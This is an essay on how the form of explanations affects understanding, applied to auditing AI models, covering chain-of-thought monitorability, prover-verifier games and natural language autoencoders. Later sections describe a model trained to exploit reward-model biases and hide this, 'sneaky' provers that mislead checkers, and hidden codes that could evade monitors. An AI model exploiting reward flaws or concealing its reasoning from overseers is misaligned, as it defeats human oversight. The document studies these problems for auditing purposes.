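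Rago and colleagues also tested whether participants understood the explanations by asking them to choose the correct meaning of an explanation's percentages from four options, so a guess would be right 25% of the time. For Occlusion-1, their estimates imply that about 24% of the public and 39% of the medical students chose correctly. They combined the chart and text versions in this test, so we can't tell which form worked better. But the results show that people can give their own understanding a decent score while hardly knowing what the numbers mean.

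Readers can easily mistake each percentage for that feature's share of the total risk, whether they see the chart or the text. For the patient with the swallowing problem, the importances of the five features that raise the risk add up to about 111 points, although her total risk is only 31.9%. The sum can correctly exceed the total because Occlusion-1 resets one feature at a time, and removing any one of several important features can eliminate most of the risk.

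People can even prefer a form of explanation that they understand less well. According to Rago and colleagues, Szymanski and colleagues found that lay users preferred visual explanations to textual ones but often misinterpreted the visual ones. An organisation that bases its report format on auditors' preferences might therefore choose the wrong one.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested performance as well as opinions. They had 213 people adjust the settings of a simulated egg-cooking machine, such as the egg's mass and starting temperature, to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. An optimisation program recommended imperfect settings. Participants had five attempts at each egg. They cooked three eggs with only these recommendations, then three more with an explanation of which settings to change and within what ranges.

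Three groups of 71 participants each received the explanation as a bar chart, a rule, or a sentence or two of ordinary language. A rule might give a range of 70 to 74 for the mass and 0.6 to 0.9 for the yolk-to-white ratio, and mark the other settings as ones to leave alone. The language version, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked, gave exactly the same ranges and instructions in words. The bar chart matched the other two less closely, because the length and direction of its bars showed how much a setting was likely to affect the result, which the rules did not convey in the same way.

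Participants cooked 185 perfect eggs out of 639 (29%) without an explanation and 344 out of 639 (54%) with one. The paper also gives average success rates of 32% and 59%, which don't quite match these counts, but the gain is similar. The three formats did not differ significantly in the success rate, the number of attempts or how well people thought they understood the recommendations.

The explanations gave participants new information about which settings to change, so the 25-point gain is mainly an effect of content. Practice may also have contributed, because everyone did the eggs without explanations first. Participants could use the explanation without understanding the machine at all, since they only had to move the right sliders into the right ranges. In 56% of the successful cases, they never tried a value outside those ranges.

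### Explanations that readers can handle

*Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025) compared static explanations of a bird-identification model with interactive versions. The 24 participants had varying experience of machine learning and birdwatching. They could use a slider to hide less important parts of an explanation, point at part of the bird to see its name, or edit the picture and watch the model's prediction and explanation change.

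Participants preferred the version with pop-up names to the static one, but didn't rate their understanding of the model any higher for the interactive versions. The interactive versions also differed in content, because the names added information and the picture editor let people see how the model responded to 64 versions of the bird, in effect letting them experiment on it. Panigrahi and colleagues acknowledge that the versions are not directly comparable and call for more carefully controlled experiments.

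Their observations are still useful. Six participants liked the slider version because it sorted the bird's parts by importance, which spared them from comparing the scores themselves. Sorting adds no information, since a patient reader could work out the order from the same scores. Six others used the picture editor to work out what a confusing part of the static explanation meant. One version crossed out the names of features missing from the picture, and participants understood this poor choice of notation only with the extra evidence they got from changing the bird and seeing the labels change.

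*Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (2015) provides a better-controlled demonstration, using problems like the one about breast cancer. Participants who could rearrange the information on cards solved more of these problems, whether the cards used frequencies or probabilities. Neither having all the groups and subgroups spelled out on the cards nor being more interested in the task was enough to explain the gain. The cards seem to have helped people organise the facts for themselves, so an auditor might benefit from being able to rearrange a list of features as well as receiving it in a sensible order.

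Interactive formats can also take readers longer without improving their comprehension. *Scrollytelling as an Alternative Format for Privacy Policies* (2026) tested several ways of presenting privacy policies, including one in which text and graphics unfold as the reader scrolls. Readers of the scrolling version and of plain text answered comprehension questions about equally well, in a median time of about 240 seconds, though people found the scrolling version clearer and more enjoyable. Readers of an interactive visualisation took about 328 seconds and were no more accurate. Most readers answered most of the questions correctly in every format, so a better format had little room to improve scores.

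The effect of presentation order is easier to isolate. In *Multimodal Data Comprehension* (2026), one group sees a chart and then a text about the same data, and another sees the text first. Each participant writes down what they understand after the first item and revises it after the second. By the end, both groups have seen the same material, so differences between their revised answers should come from the order. The same design could test whether auditors should see a circuit diagram before or after its written description.

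### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in how strictly they control the content of the explanations, how they test readers' understanding, and whom they recruit, but none of the readers was doing an auditor's job.

| Experiment | Was the content the same? | How was grasp measured? | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage | Yes, apart from rounding and the wording of the question | Correct answers and methods | Students |
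| Huysmans and colleagues | Yes, for tables, trees and simple rules | Accuracy and time | Business students |
| Lage and colleagues | Only for named concepts against written-out conditions | Accuracy and time | Online workers |
| Rago and colleagues | Yes, for the Occlusion-1 chart and text | Ratings only, when comparing form | Public and medical students |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Yes for rules and sentences, less clearly for charts | Task success and ratings | Public |
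| Panigrahi and colleagues | No | Mainly ratings and interviews | Mixed, some with machine learning experience |

The form of an explanation should matter most when it removes work that the task would otherwise require. This is consistent with both the large effect of natural frequencies and the null result for eggs. A reader has to combine three facts correctly to solve the cancer problem, and with natural frequencies part of that calculation is already done. Cooking an egg requires reading off a few ranges, which none of the three formats makes difficult.

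Form should also matter more in longer explanations. The egg rules often fit into one or two sentences, so a reader could take them in all at once regardless of their arrangement. Nobody can do that with labels for 16,384 features. A reader would have to search them, and a good arrangement can save a lot of searching, as it did in Larkin and Simon's pulley problem. It is therefore plausible that form matters more in long explanations, but none of the AI studies tested any of nearly this length.

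The role of expertise is less clear. Medical students rated the Occlusion-1 chart and text about equally, while the public preferred the text, perhaps because medical students see more charts. But physicians benefited from natural frequencies even though they regularly deal with test results. Knowing a subject well may not help much if the notation still requires a hard calculation.

Text may not actually affect the public and the medical students differently. Rago and colleagues estimate that text raised the public's ratings by between 0.2 and 1.9 points compared with the chart. For the medical students, the estimate runs from a fall of about 1.0 points to a rise of about 0.8. Both results are consistent with text raising ratings by half a point in each group.

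The egg experiment has a similar limitation. With two groups of n readers, the smallest difference that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

2.8 × SD × √(2/n)

where SD, the standard deviation, measures how much individual scores vary. In the egg experiment, SD was 0.32 and n was 71, which gives about 0.15. A true difference of 10 percentage points between two formats would have had only about an even chance of showing up. Chakraborty and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a small effect, one-fifth of a standard deviation, but a comparison between separate groups would need about 390 readers per format to do that reliably. Their result rules out a very large effect of format on this task, but a difference of five or ten points could still exist, and that could matter to an organisation that runs many audits.

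Few organisations could recruit 390 human auditors for each version of a report. Investigator agents are much easier to test in large numbers, but the same formula applies to them. If an agent succeeds in half its audits, the SD is 0.5, and 16 audits of one model with each form would reliably reveal only differences of at least about 50 percentage points. Running 16 audits on each of AuditBench's 56 models would give 896 audits per form, enough to detect a difference of about 7 points if every audit were independent. However, an agent that misses a behaviour once is likely to miss it again, so repeated audits of the same model are not independent and the smallest detectable difference would be larger than 7 points.

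## False confidence and the cost of checking

People can feel that they understand an explanation when they don't. Most readers of the QCancer explanations misread the percentages, yet the public rated their understanding at 5.5 out of 10 or higher. An auditor with the same misplaced confidence might stop investigating and write the report. Changing an explanation's form could therefore do harm if it increased readers' confidence more than their understanding.

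### The feeling of understanding

People tend to accept an explanation when it feels right, and then stop looking for a better one. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that this feeling is a poor guide to truth. The ancient physician Galen presumably had it when he blamed a patient's melancholy on black bile, as did alchemists with their own false theories. Trout thinks the feeling is largely a kind of confidence, and that people are generally overconfident. Hindsight makes this worse, because once we have heard an explanation, we can think we would have expected the outcome anyway.

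Trout accepts that the feeling sometimes accompanies the truth. Darwin found natural selection a satisfying explanation, and the physicist Jean Perrin thought it almost certain that molecules exist. But Perrin thought so because very different methods of measurement gave the same numbers, which would be good evidence for molecules whether or not anyone found it satisfying.

Even an unreliable feeling of understanding can be useful. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describes it as a signal that we know enough for our purposes, without which we might never stop looking for more information. He also objects that Trout relies on research about overconfidence in general, which other psychologists have criticised, and cites no studies of how people judge explanations.

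### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) tested how accurately people judge their own understanding of how things work. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, they taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. After each task, they rated their original understanding again.

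Participants' ratings fell sharply during the study, and many were shocked by how little they had known. The effect was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as national capitals, film plots and how to cook pasta. If auditors are similar, they will judge fairly well whether they remember a feature's label but overestimate how well they understand the mechanism the feature belongs to.

Ylikoski lists four causes that Rozenblit and Keil suggest, all of which could affect auditors. One is that people may confuse what they can see with what they know, so an auditor with a circuit diagram on screen may not notice how little they could explain without it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* raises a similar worry about answers that people can easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

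People may also feel that they know how something works when they know only what it does. An auditor can learn that a component checks whether two digits match without learning how it checks. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that everyday language encourages this confusion, since someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to operate it.

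The other two causes are that people rarely know what a complete explanation would look like, so they can't easily test themselves against one, and that they seldom have to write explanations, so they get little feedback.

An organisation could ask auditors to explain a mechanism in their own words before they sign off on a finding. This might also make them more careful about the rest of the report. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who tried to explain one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. But Ylikoski notes that research on reading comprehension gives some reason to doubt that people can easily learn to judge their own understanding. He adds that scientists who work in groups have a further problem, because nobody can feel how well a colleague understands something. Auditors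 who work in teams have the same problem.

Explanations of AI systems can make people more confident without helping them judge what they know. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little technical knowledge, who had to decide whether to adopt a health wristband for elderly patients or an algorithm that predicts employment. A researcher answered any questions they asked. The participants became more confident, but they had difficulty assessing their own understanding and sometimes tried to leave it to someone else to understand the system.

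### When the feeling is a better guide

Grimm (2005), in *Understanding as an Epistemic Goal*, partly defends the feeling of understanding. He holds that people have a capacity for grasping how one thing depends on another, and that using it comes with a distinctive and pleasant experience. Astrologers and conspiracy theorists have this experience too, but Grimm calls the capacity conditionally reliable rather than unreliable, because whether people grasp real dependencies is determined largely by the quality of their background beliefs. Similarly, valid reasoning leads to true conclusions if it starts from true premises.

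This seems right, but an auditor can't tell from the feeling whether the condition holds. In Geiger and colleagues' example, two circuits give the correct answer for every input but respond differently when someone reverses their first step. An auditor given the wrong circuit would see it match all the network's answers and would feel as satisfied as one given the right circuit. The feeling deserves more weight if the auditor already has good evidence against the alternatives.

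De Regt also disagreed with Trout, arguing in *Discussion note: Making sense of understanding* (2004) that understanding matters to whether we should accept a theory, and accusing Trout of treating it as irrelevant or even dangerous. Trout replied in *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* that de Regt had overlooked his distinction between genuine and counterfeit understanding. De Regt judges a theory's intelligibility by what scientists can do with it, not by how they feel about it, so someone can accept his test and still agree with Trout that a feeling of understanding proves little.

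### Reading more than an explanation states

Someone can understand every statement in an explanation and still be wrong about what it leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew almost nothing about machine learning. The participants read explanations of models that use measurements such as glucose, insulin and body mass index to predict whether someone has a high risk of a chronic disease. For half of them the model was a decision tree, and for the rest it was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each measurement a weight. These models are simple enough that the researchers could ensure every explanation was accurate.

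Each participant saw four explanations:

- the model itself, shown as a tree or a formula;
- feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall;
- a decision surface, which shows how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the others stay fixed;
- a counterfactual, a sentence giving the smallest change to someone's measurements that would produce a better prediction.

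After each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the feature importance chart showed whether glucose was the most important measurement. It couldn't show whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would increase their predicted risk, because the bars show the size of each measurement's influence but not its direction.

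| Explanation | Correct about stated information | Recognised that unstated information could not be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures follow from the regression that Xuan and colleagues report. Someone guessing at random among the three answers would recognise unstated information a third of the time, so most of these explanations led people to do worse than chance. Participants seem to have been reluctant to answer "cannot infer", choosing it for fewer than two of the eight statements on average, although it was correct for four.

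For both the feature importance chart and the model itself, participants who wrongly drew a conclusion about unstated information were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't draw one.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations people understand easily are also more likely to mislead them. The data only loosely support this. The decision surface and the feature importance chart were easiest to understand, and participants did worst with them on unstated information. But in the regression neither was significantly worse than the model itself, and only the counterfactual clearly differed from it. Participants who understood more of the stated information were also no worse at recognising what was unstated. Because the four explanations differed in content as well as form, the study can't show that making the same content clearer causes people to read more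 into it. It does show that an accurate explanation can be easy to read and still leave most readers with a false belief about the model.

### Why this matters when ruling something out

The harm from reading too much into an explanation depends on what the auditor is trying to find out. Suppose an auditor looking for hidden behaviour wrongly concludes from a feature importance chart that higher insulin always raises the predicted risk. A few test cases will probably correct the mistake. But if an auditor trying to rule out a behaviour concludes that it is absent because the explanation shows no sign of it, they may see nothing left to test.

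How much the auditor can conclude depends on how likely the explanation was to include the behaviour if it existed. Let p be the probability that the model has the behaviour, as judged before reading, and c the probability that the explanation would reveal the behaviour if the model had it. If the explanation never reports behaviours that don't exist, then after reading one that doesn't mention it,

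P(behaviour | not in the explanation) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

If p is 20% and c is 60%, the remaining risk is about 9%. The explanation has roughly halved the risk, but an auditor who treats it as complete will assume there is none. To reduce the risk to 1%, c would have to be about 96%.

Few explanations come with an estimate of c. In the ten-input classifier, the auditor could rule out input 8 because the rule covered every input that mattered. When a circuit diagram has no arrow from one component to another, researchers may have looked for a connection and found none, or nobody may have looked. Marking untested connections on the diagram would make an auditor less likely to confuse the two cases. These marks would add content, because a reader could not work them out from the arrows. Xuan and colleagues likewise recommend stating an explanation's limitations.

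### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test, with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

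More recent work suggests that this also happens with language models. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions using a language model's responses. People relied more on both correct and incorrect answers when the response included an explanation. They relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

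Both experiments measured how often people accepted an answer, not how well they understood a model, and neither involved an audit. But an auditor also has to decide whether to accept an explanation, and a fluent one could make a false claim about a network more convincing. This is a particular worry with machine-written descriptions of activations, which can contain false details.

### Checkability

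*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations help people make decisions with AI advice only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. An account of how the system reached its answer doesn't by itself make that possible. Fok and Weld think so many studies find no benefit from explanations because most explanations don't make verification easy, and for many tasks no explanation could.

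If an AI system only states which exit of a maze is reachable, a person has to solve the maze to confirm the answer. If it also draws the route, the person can check whether the line crosses a wall. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues used mazes of this kind in five studies with 731 participants in total (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2023). They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and found that people's acceptance of wrong answers depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money was at stake. When the maze was hard, an easy-to-follow explanation made people less likely to accept a wrong answer.

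These results are compatible with those of Bansal and colleagues. Highlighting a phrase in a law school question may barely reduce the work of checking the answer, so the reader has little reason to do more than trust it. Showing a route through a maze makes checking much easier.

For an auditor, the choice can take a simple form. If a check would certainly expose a false claim, it is worth making when

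q × L > k

where q is the probability that the claim is false, L is the loss from missing the error, and k is the cost of the check. Suppose an auditor thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being false and that a missed error would take two hours to put right. The check is then worth up to 12 minutes. If it takes longer, an auditor who trusts the claim without checking is not necessarily being careless.

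### Ten claims in one hour

Suppose two reports on a network make the same ten claims in the same words. The plain report contains only the claims, while the annotated report also gives a test for each one. Each test is an input, with an intervention on the network if necessary, for which the claim and a plausible alternative predict different results.

For example, one claim might be that component A feeds into component C, which compares it with component B. The annotation could read: "Remove component A and enter 5, 5, 2, 9. The answer should change from no to yes." In the alternative circuit that Geiger and colleagues describe, removing the first component would leave the answer at no, which would refute the claim. If the claim is that feature 13143 responds to every word that begins with "sta", the word "state" would be a good test.

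The auditor has one hour. She needs 1 minute to read a claim, 14 minutes to devise a good test, and 4 minutes to run a test and compare the result with the prediction.

| | Time per claim | Claims tested in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Plain report | 1 + 14 + 4 = 19 minutes | 3 |
| Annotated report | 1 + 4 = 5 minutes | 10, with 10 minutes left over |

Suppose one of the ten claims is false and a good test always exposes it. An auditor who tests three claims at random from the plain report has a 30% chance of finding the error, but with the annotated report she is sure to find it.

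The difference could be larger in practice. By the earlier calculation, a check is worth at most 12 minutes of an auditor's time. An auditor who follows that calculation will test none of the claims in the plain report, where each check takes 18 minutes after reading, and all of the claims in the annotated report, where each check takes 4 minutes.

An investigator agent has a limit on tokens instead of minutes. Suppose it has 25,000 tokens, as in AuditBench, and needs 5,000 to devise and run its own test but 1,500 to run one from the report. It can then test five claims from the plain report or all ten from the annotated one. Tests that use few tokens may be especially useful to agents because the output of their other tools can mislead them.

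All of this assumes that the suggested tests are good. The person or model that wrote a false claim may also have chosen a test that the claim happens to pass. If each suggested test had only a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, the auditor with the annotated report would find the error half the time, which is still better than the 30% she would get from three tests of her own. If the chance fell below 30%, her own tests would be the better choice. She could also split the hour, running eight of the suggested tests in 40 minutes and spending another 18 on her own test of one of those claims. This would give her some protection against a writer who chose easy tests.

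Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, recommends a similar discipline to scientists. Heck argues that trying to refute explanations makes people more aware of how provisional those explanations are, and that preregistration, in which researchers write down their predictions before seeing the data, helps expose illusions of understanding. An auditor could write down what each claim predicts before testing it. The auditor would then be less likely to believe, in hindsight, that the claim had implied an unexpected result all along.

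Tests are less useful for claims that something never happens. A report can name one pair of rows to show that input 7 of the ten-input classifier can change the decision, but no single pair can show that input 8 never does. The report could name the pair most likely to reveal an effect, but only if its writer knew which pair that was. Annotations can therefore help an auditor find false claims quickly, but they give her little assurance that a behaviour is absent.

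### Is a suggested test form or content?

Whether a suggested test counts as form or content depends on whether it follows from the rest of the explanation. The prediction about removing component A follows from the description of the circuit, so a reader with unlimited time could have worked it out. By the lossless-translation test, it adds no content, but it saves the auditor a deduction, much as natural frequencies save the reader a multiplication.

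The test with "state" is different. Anyone could use the claim to predict that feature 13143 should respond to "state", but nothing in the claim singles out that word from the hundreds that begin with "sta". If the writer chose it because similar features in the network suggested a gap, the choice gives the reader information about the network that isn't in the claim. Even in the first example, the choice of test may show which alternative the writer took seriously.

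An auditor who runs a test gets new evidence from the network in either case. Her gain in accuracy then comes partly from content that neither report contained, even if the annotation itself added none. To measure the effect of form alone, an experimenter could have a program generate every test from the claims, without access to the network, and compare auditors who receive these tests with auditors who don't. Both groups should be free to run tests, since the annotations are meant to help auditors get that evidence quickly. A third group could receive tests chosen by someone who had studied the network, which would show how much that person's knowledge adds.

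## Machine-written explanations: information, readability and truth

A language model can write false statements fluently, and it can reason correctly in a form that an auditor can't follow. Researchers have begun to measure the information, readability and truth of machine-written explanations separately, and the results often differ.

### Complete reasoning that a reader cannot follow

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, scored language models' written reasoning for legibility and coverage, each on a scale from 0 to 4. Legibility is how well the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning without help. Coverage is how much of the reasoning needed to reach the answer appears in the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, did the scoring using instructions written by Emmons and colleagues.

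The instructions include examples about a right triangle whose shorter sides are 3 and 4, so that the longest side is 5:

| Reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A complete derivation in English | 4 | 4 |
| A complete derivation in German | 0 | 4 |
| "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5." | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| A complete derivation, then a switch to an invented "Newton's law of triangles" | 4 | 4 |

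The German derivation gets zero for legibility because the question was in English. Anyone with a translator could recover every step, so the only problem is its form, and only for some readers. The single line about the square root of 25 is easy to read but leaves out steps, and rearranging it would not supply them.

The last example ends with a made-up law and a wrong calculation, but it gets full marks on both scales because the model answered 5 and anyone can read the steps that lead to 5. So neither scale measures whether everything in the text is true. They don't measure faithfulness either, since a model could recall an answer from memory, write out a textbook derivation and get full marks.

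Emmons and colleagues scored only the reasoning behind correct answers to hard questions, such as those from graduate-level science tests and mathematics competitions. On an easy question, the model may not need the written steps and could add them afterwards as a justification. If the answer is wrong, muddled reasoning may only show that the question was too hard.

Researchers tested the scoring by deliberately damaging good reasoning. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language reduced legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Deleting steps reduced coverage, but the remaining text often stayed legible.

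Five models from 2025 scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most legible reasoning but only the third-best coverage, because its reasoning sometimes supported one answer before it gave another without justification. Qwen3 235B had the lowest scores on both scales, and its reasoning sometimes seemed to hide a guess at a crucial step.

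These scores are encouraging, but they are a language model's estimates of what people could follow, and Emmons and colleagues did not test human readers on the same material. The models whose reasoning was scored also had no particular reason to hide it, so an auditor who suspects deliberate concealment would need the separate stress tests that Emmons and colleagues recommend.

### Training a model to be easy to check

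Emmons and colleagues advise against using their scores as a training target, since a model might learn to score well without becoming any clearer. Earlier, in 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did train models to write for a reader, but they used school mathematics problems with known answers. In their "prover-verifier games", a stronger model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, while a "sneaky" prover earns one for incorrect solutions that fool the verifier. The verifier then learns from both kinds of solution, and the game repeats.

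Kirchner and colleagues found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to check. They also trained models to convince a weaker one, with a "helpful" prover giving correct solutions and a "sneaky" prover giving incorrect ones. As this training went on, people with limited time judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but were misled more often by the sneaky prover's.

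Kirchner and colleagues measured whether readers could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so the property they called "legibility" is closer to checkability. Their training method depends on knowing the correct answer to each problem. Nobody has a set of correct answers for what activations mean, so training a model to describe them requires some other test of success.

### From an activation to text and back

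Natural language autoencoders use reconstruction as that test. A good description, on this approach, is one from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two adapted copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and works as follows:

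1. The target model reads some text. Researchers take its activation h at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. The activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one word in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that h came from, reads the passages and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

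Training makes the average squared distance between the two as small as possible:

loss = E‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If outputting the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

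A description in English may give an auditor far more usable information than thousands of unlabelled numbers, although a fixed verbalizer can't add Shannon information about what the target model read. The auditor loses some content in exchange for a more readable form, since the reconstruction is never perfect, and must also deal with any falsehoods the verbalizer introduces.

### What keeps the text readable

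The loss doesn't require the description to be readable or true. Gibberish would earn the same reward as English if the reconstructor could decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that unmodified copies of the target model produced nonsense when given an activation in place of a word. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

They solved this with a "warm start", in which Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarised what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer then learned to write these summaries from the corresponding activations, while the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from straying too far from the word choices it had learned in the warm start. The autoencoders reached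 an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8 and kept the short paragraphs and bold headings of Claude's summaries.

The verbalizer produces readable text because it began by imitating readable text, which consisted of another model's guesses about the target model's internal processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that imitating these guesses introduces unknown biases.

Text that looks like English could still contain a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of one when they altered the descriptions and checked whether the reconstructor could still use them. Paraphrasing a description, shuffling its bullet points or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. Shortening it to two or three sentences or removing contradictory claims lowered the FVE much more, but both changes also remove information.

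In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) reached a similar result with one of the released autoencoders, which describes activations of the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Another model rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as substituting the description of a different conversation would. Shuffling the words moved it 15.2% as far, so the reconstructor depended more on word order than on word choice. However, 5% of the rewrites moved it more than 25% as far, and nobody could identify these by reading them.

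Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how the descriptions changed during training. The descriptions became more informative on five tests for which the researchers could work out what information an activation should contain, although some gains were small. In one classification test for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%. The training rewarded information but not good writing, so the descriptions became more useful to a patient reader while their writing quality steadily declined.

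### True themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions were true by having Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the text the target model had read and compare them with that text. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description was right about the theme but wrong that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. Generally, claims about themes were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details, and even the false claims usually had some connection with the text.

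They also deleted claims one at a time to see how much each contributed to the reconstruction. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the differences were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for recurring themes and distrust isolated details. This is sensible, but recurring claims are not independent confirmations, because the same verbalizer writes every description and neighbouring activations may well be similar enough to make it repeat the same mistake.

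This analysis covers only claims about the text, which an auditor can check by reading it. It doesn't measure how often the verbalizer is wrong about the model's plans or beliefs, where an auditor needs help much more.

### An audit with and without the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions help auditors examine a model that Anthropic had trained to misbehave. The model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this.

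The auditor was an investigator agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting flaws in reward models, not just list the model's odd habits.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, reports how often auditing agents succeeded without access to the training data. Agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. At least 85% of audits with the autoencoder still failed.

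In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then read descriptions of activations from throughout the response. Some of these descriptions linked the habit to known biases in reward models. A sparse autoencoder could also show a feature for chocolate in recipes, but it didn't show what connected this habit to the others.

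The descriptions contained a crucial fact that the features lacked, so we can't attribute the difference to prose being easier to read than feature labels. That fact may not have come from the activations. The verbalizer began as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights held some knowledge of the fictitious study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the training drew out this latent knowledge. A hint from the verbalizer's weights is weaker evidence about what the target model was computing at that moment, though an auditor may not care where a correct hint comes from.

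The result also depended on the choice of layer. The successful autoencoder was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from an autoencoder trained on a later layer described individual habits but never mentioned reward models. Auditors of an ordinary model would not know in advance which layer to choose.

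When agents could also search all of the training data, the descriptions still improved their success rate. The descriptions did not help agents that could search only the early training data, which included the documents about the fictitious study. Those agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, so reading descriptions was nearly a distraction. The descriptions mainly helped agents work out what the odd habits had in common, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

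### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction is the wrong test of an explanation, because a description can pick out an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. Similarly, a witness can describe a suspect well enough for the police to find him and still be wrong about what he did.

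Suppose a verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it represents the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might hardly change the reconstruction. If the second part does affect the reconstruction, the verbalizer is scored on how close the words bring it to the original activation, whether or not they are true.

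Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an experiment on how Claude Haiku 3.5 names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers suspected that an intermediate feature represented Texas. When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Unlike reconstruction, this experiment could have refuted their explanation if the feature had played some other role.

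This is a convincing objection to treating a high FVE as evidence that a description is true. It doesn't show that the descriptions are usually false, and Šekrst and Geld accept that the descriptions can be useful as hypotheses.

Denamganaï's experiments show how large the gap can be. They used 40 real conversations and a reconstructor in place of a human reader. Given a description of one conversation's activation, the reconstructor picked the right activation out of the 40 in 95.0% of cases, compared with 2.5% by chance.

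Another model then altered the descriptions to make some of their claims false. One description contained nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version only changed "trademark" to "copyright". With altered descriptions, the reconstructor still picked out the right activation in 94.9% of cases, about as often as with the originals.

Denamganaï also tested whether the original description led to a better reconstruction than a version with one false claim. The original did better in 60.2% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. This result comes from 35 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the reconstructor may be no better than chance at distinguishing the two.

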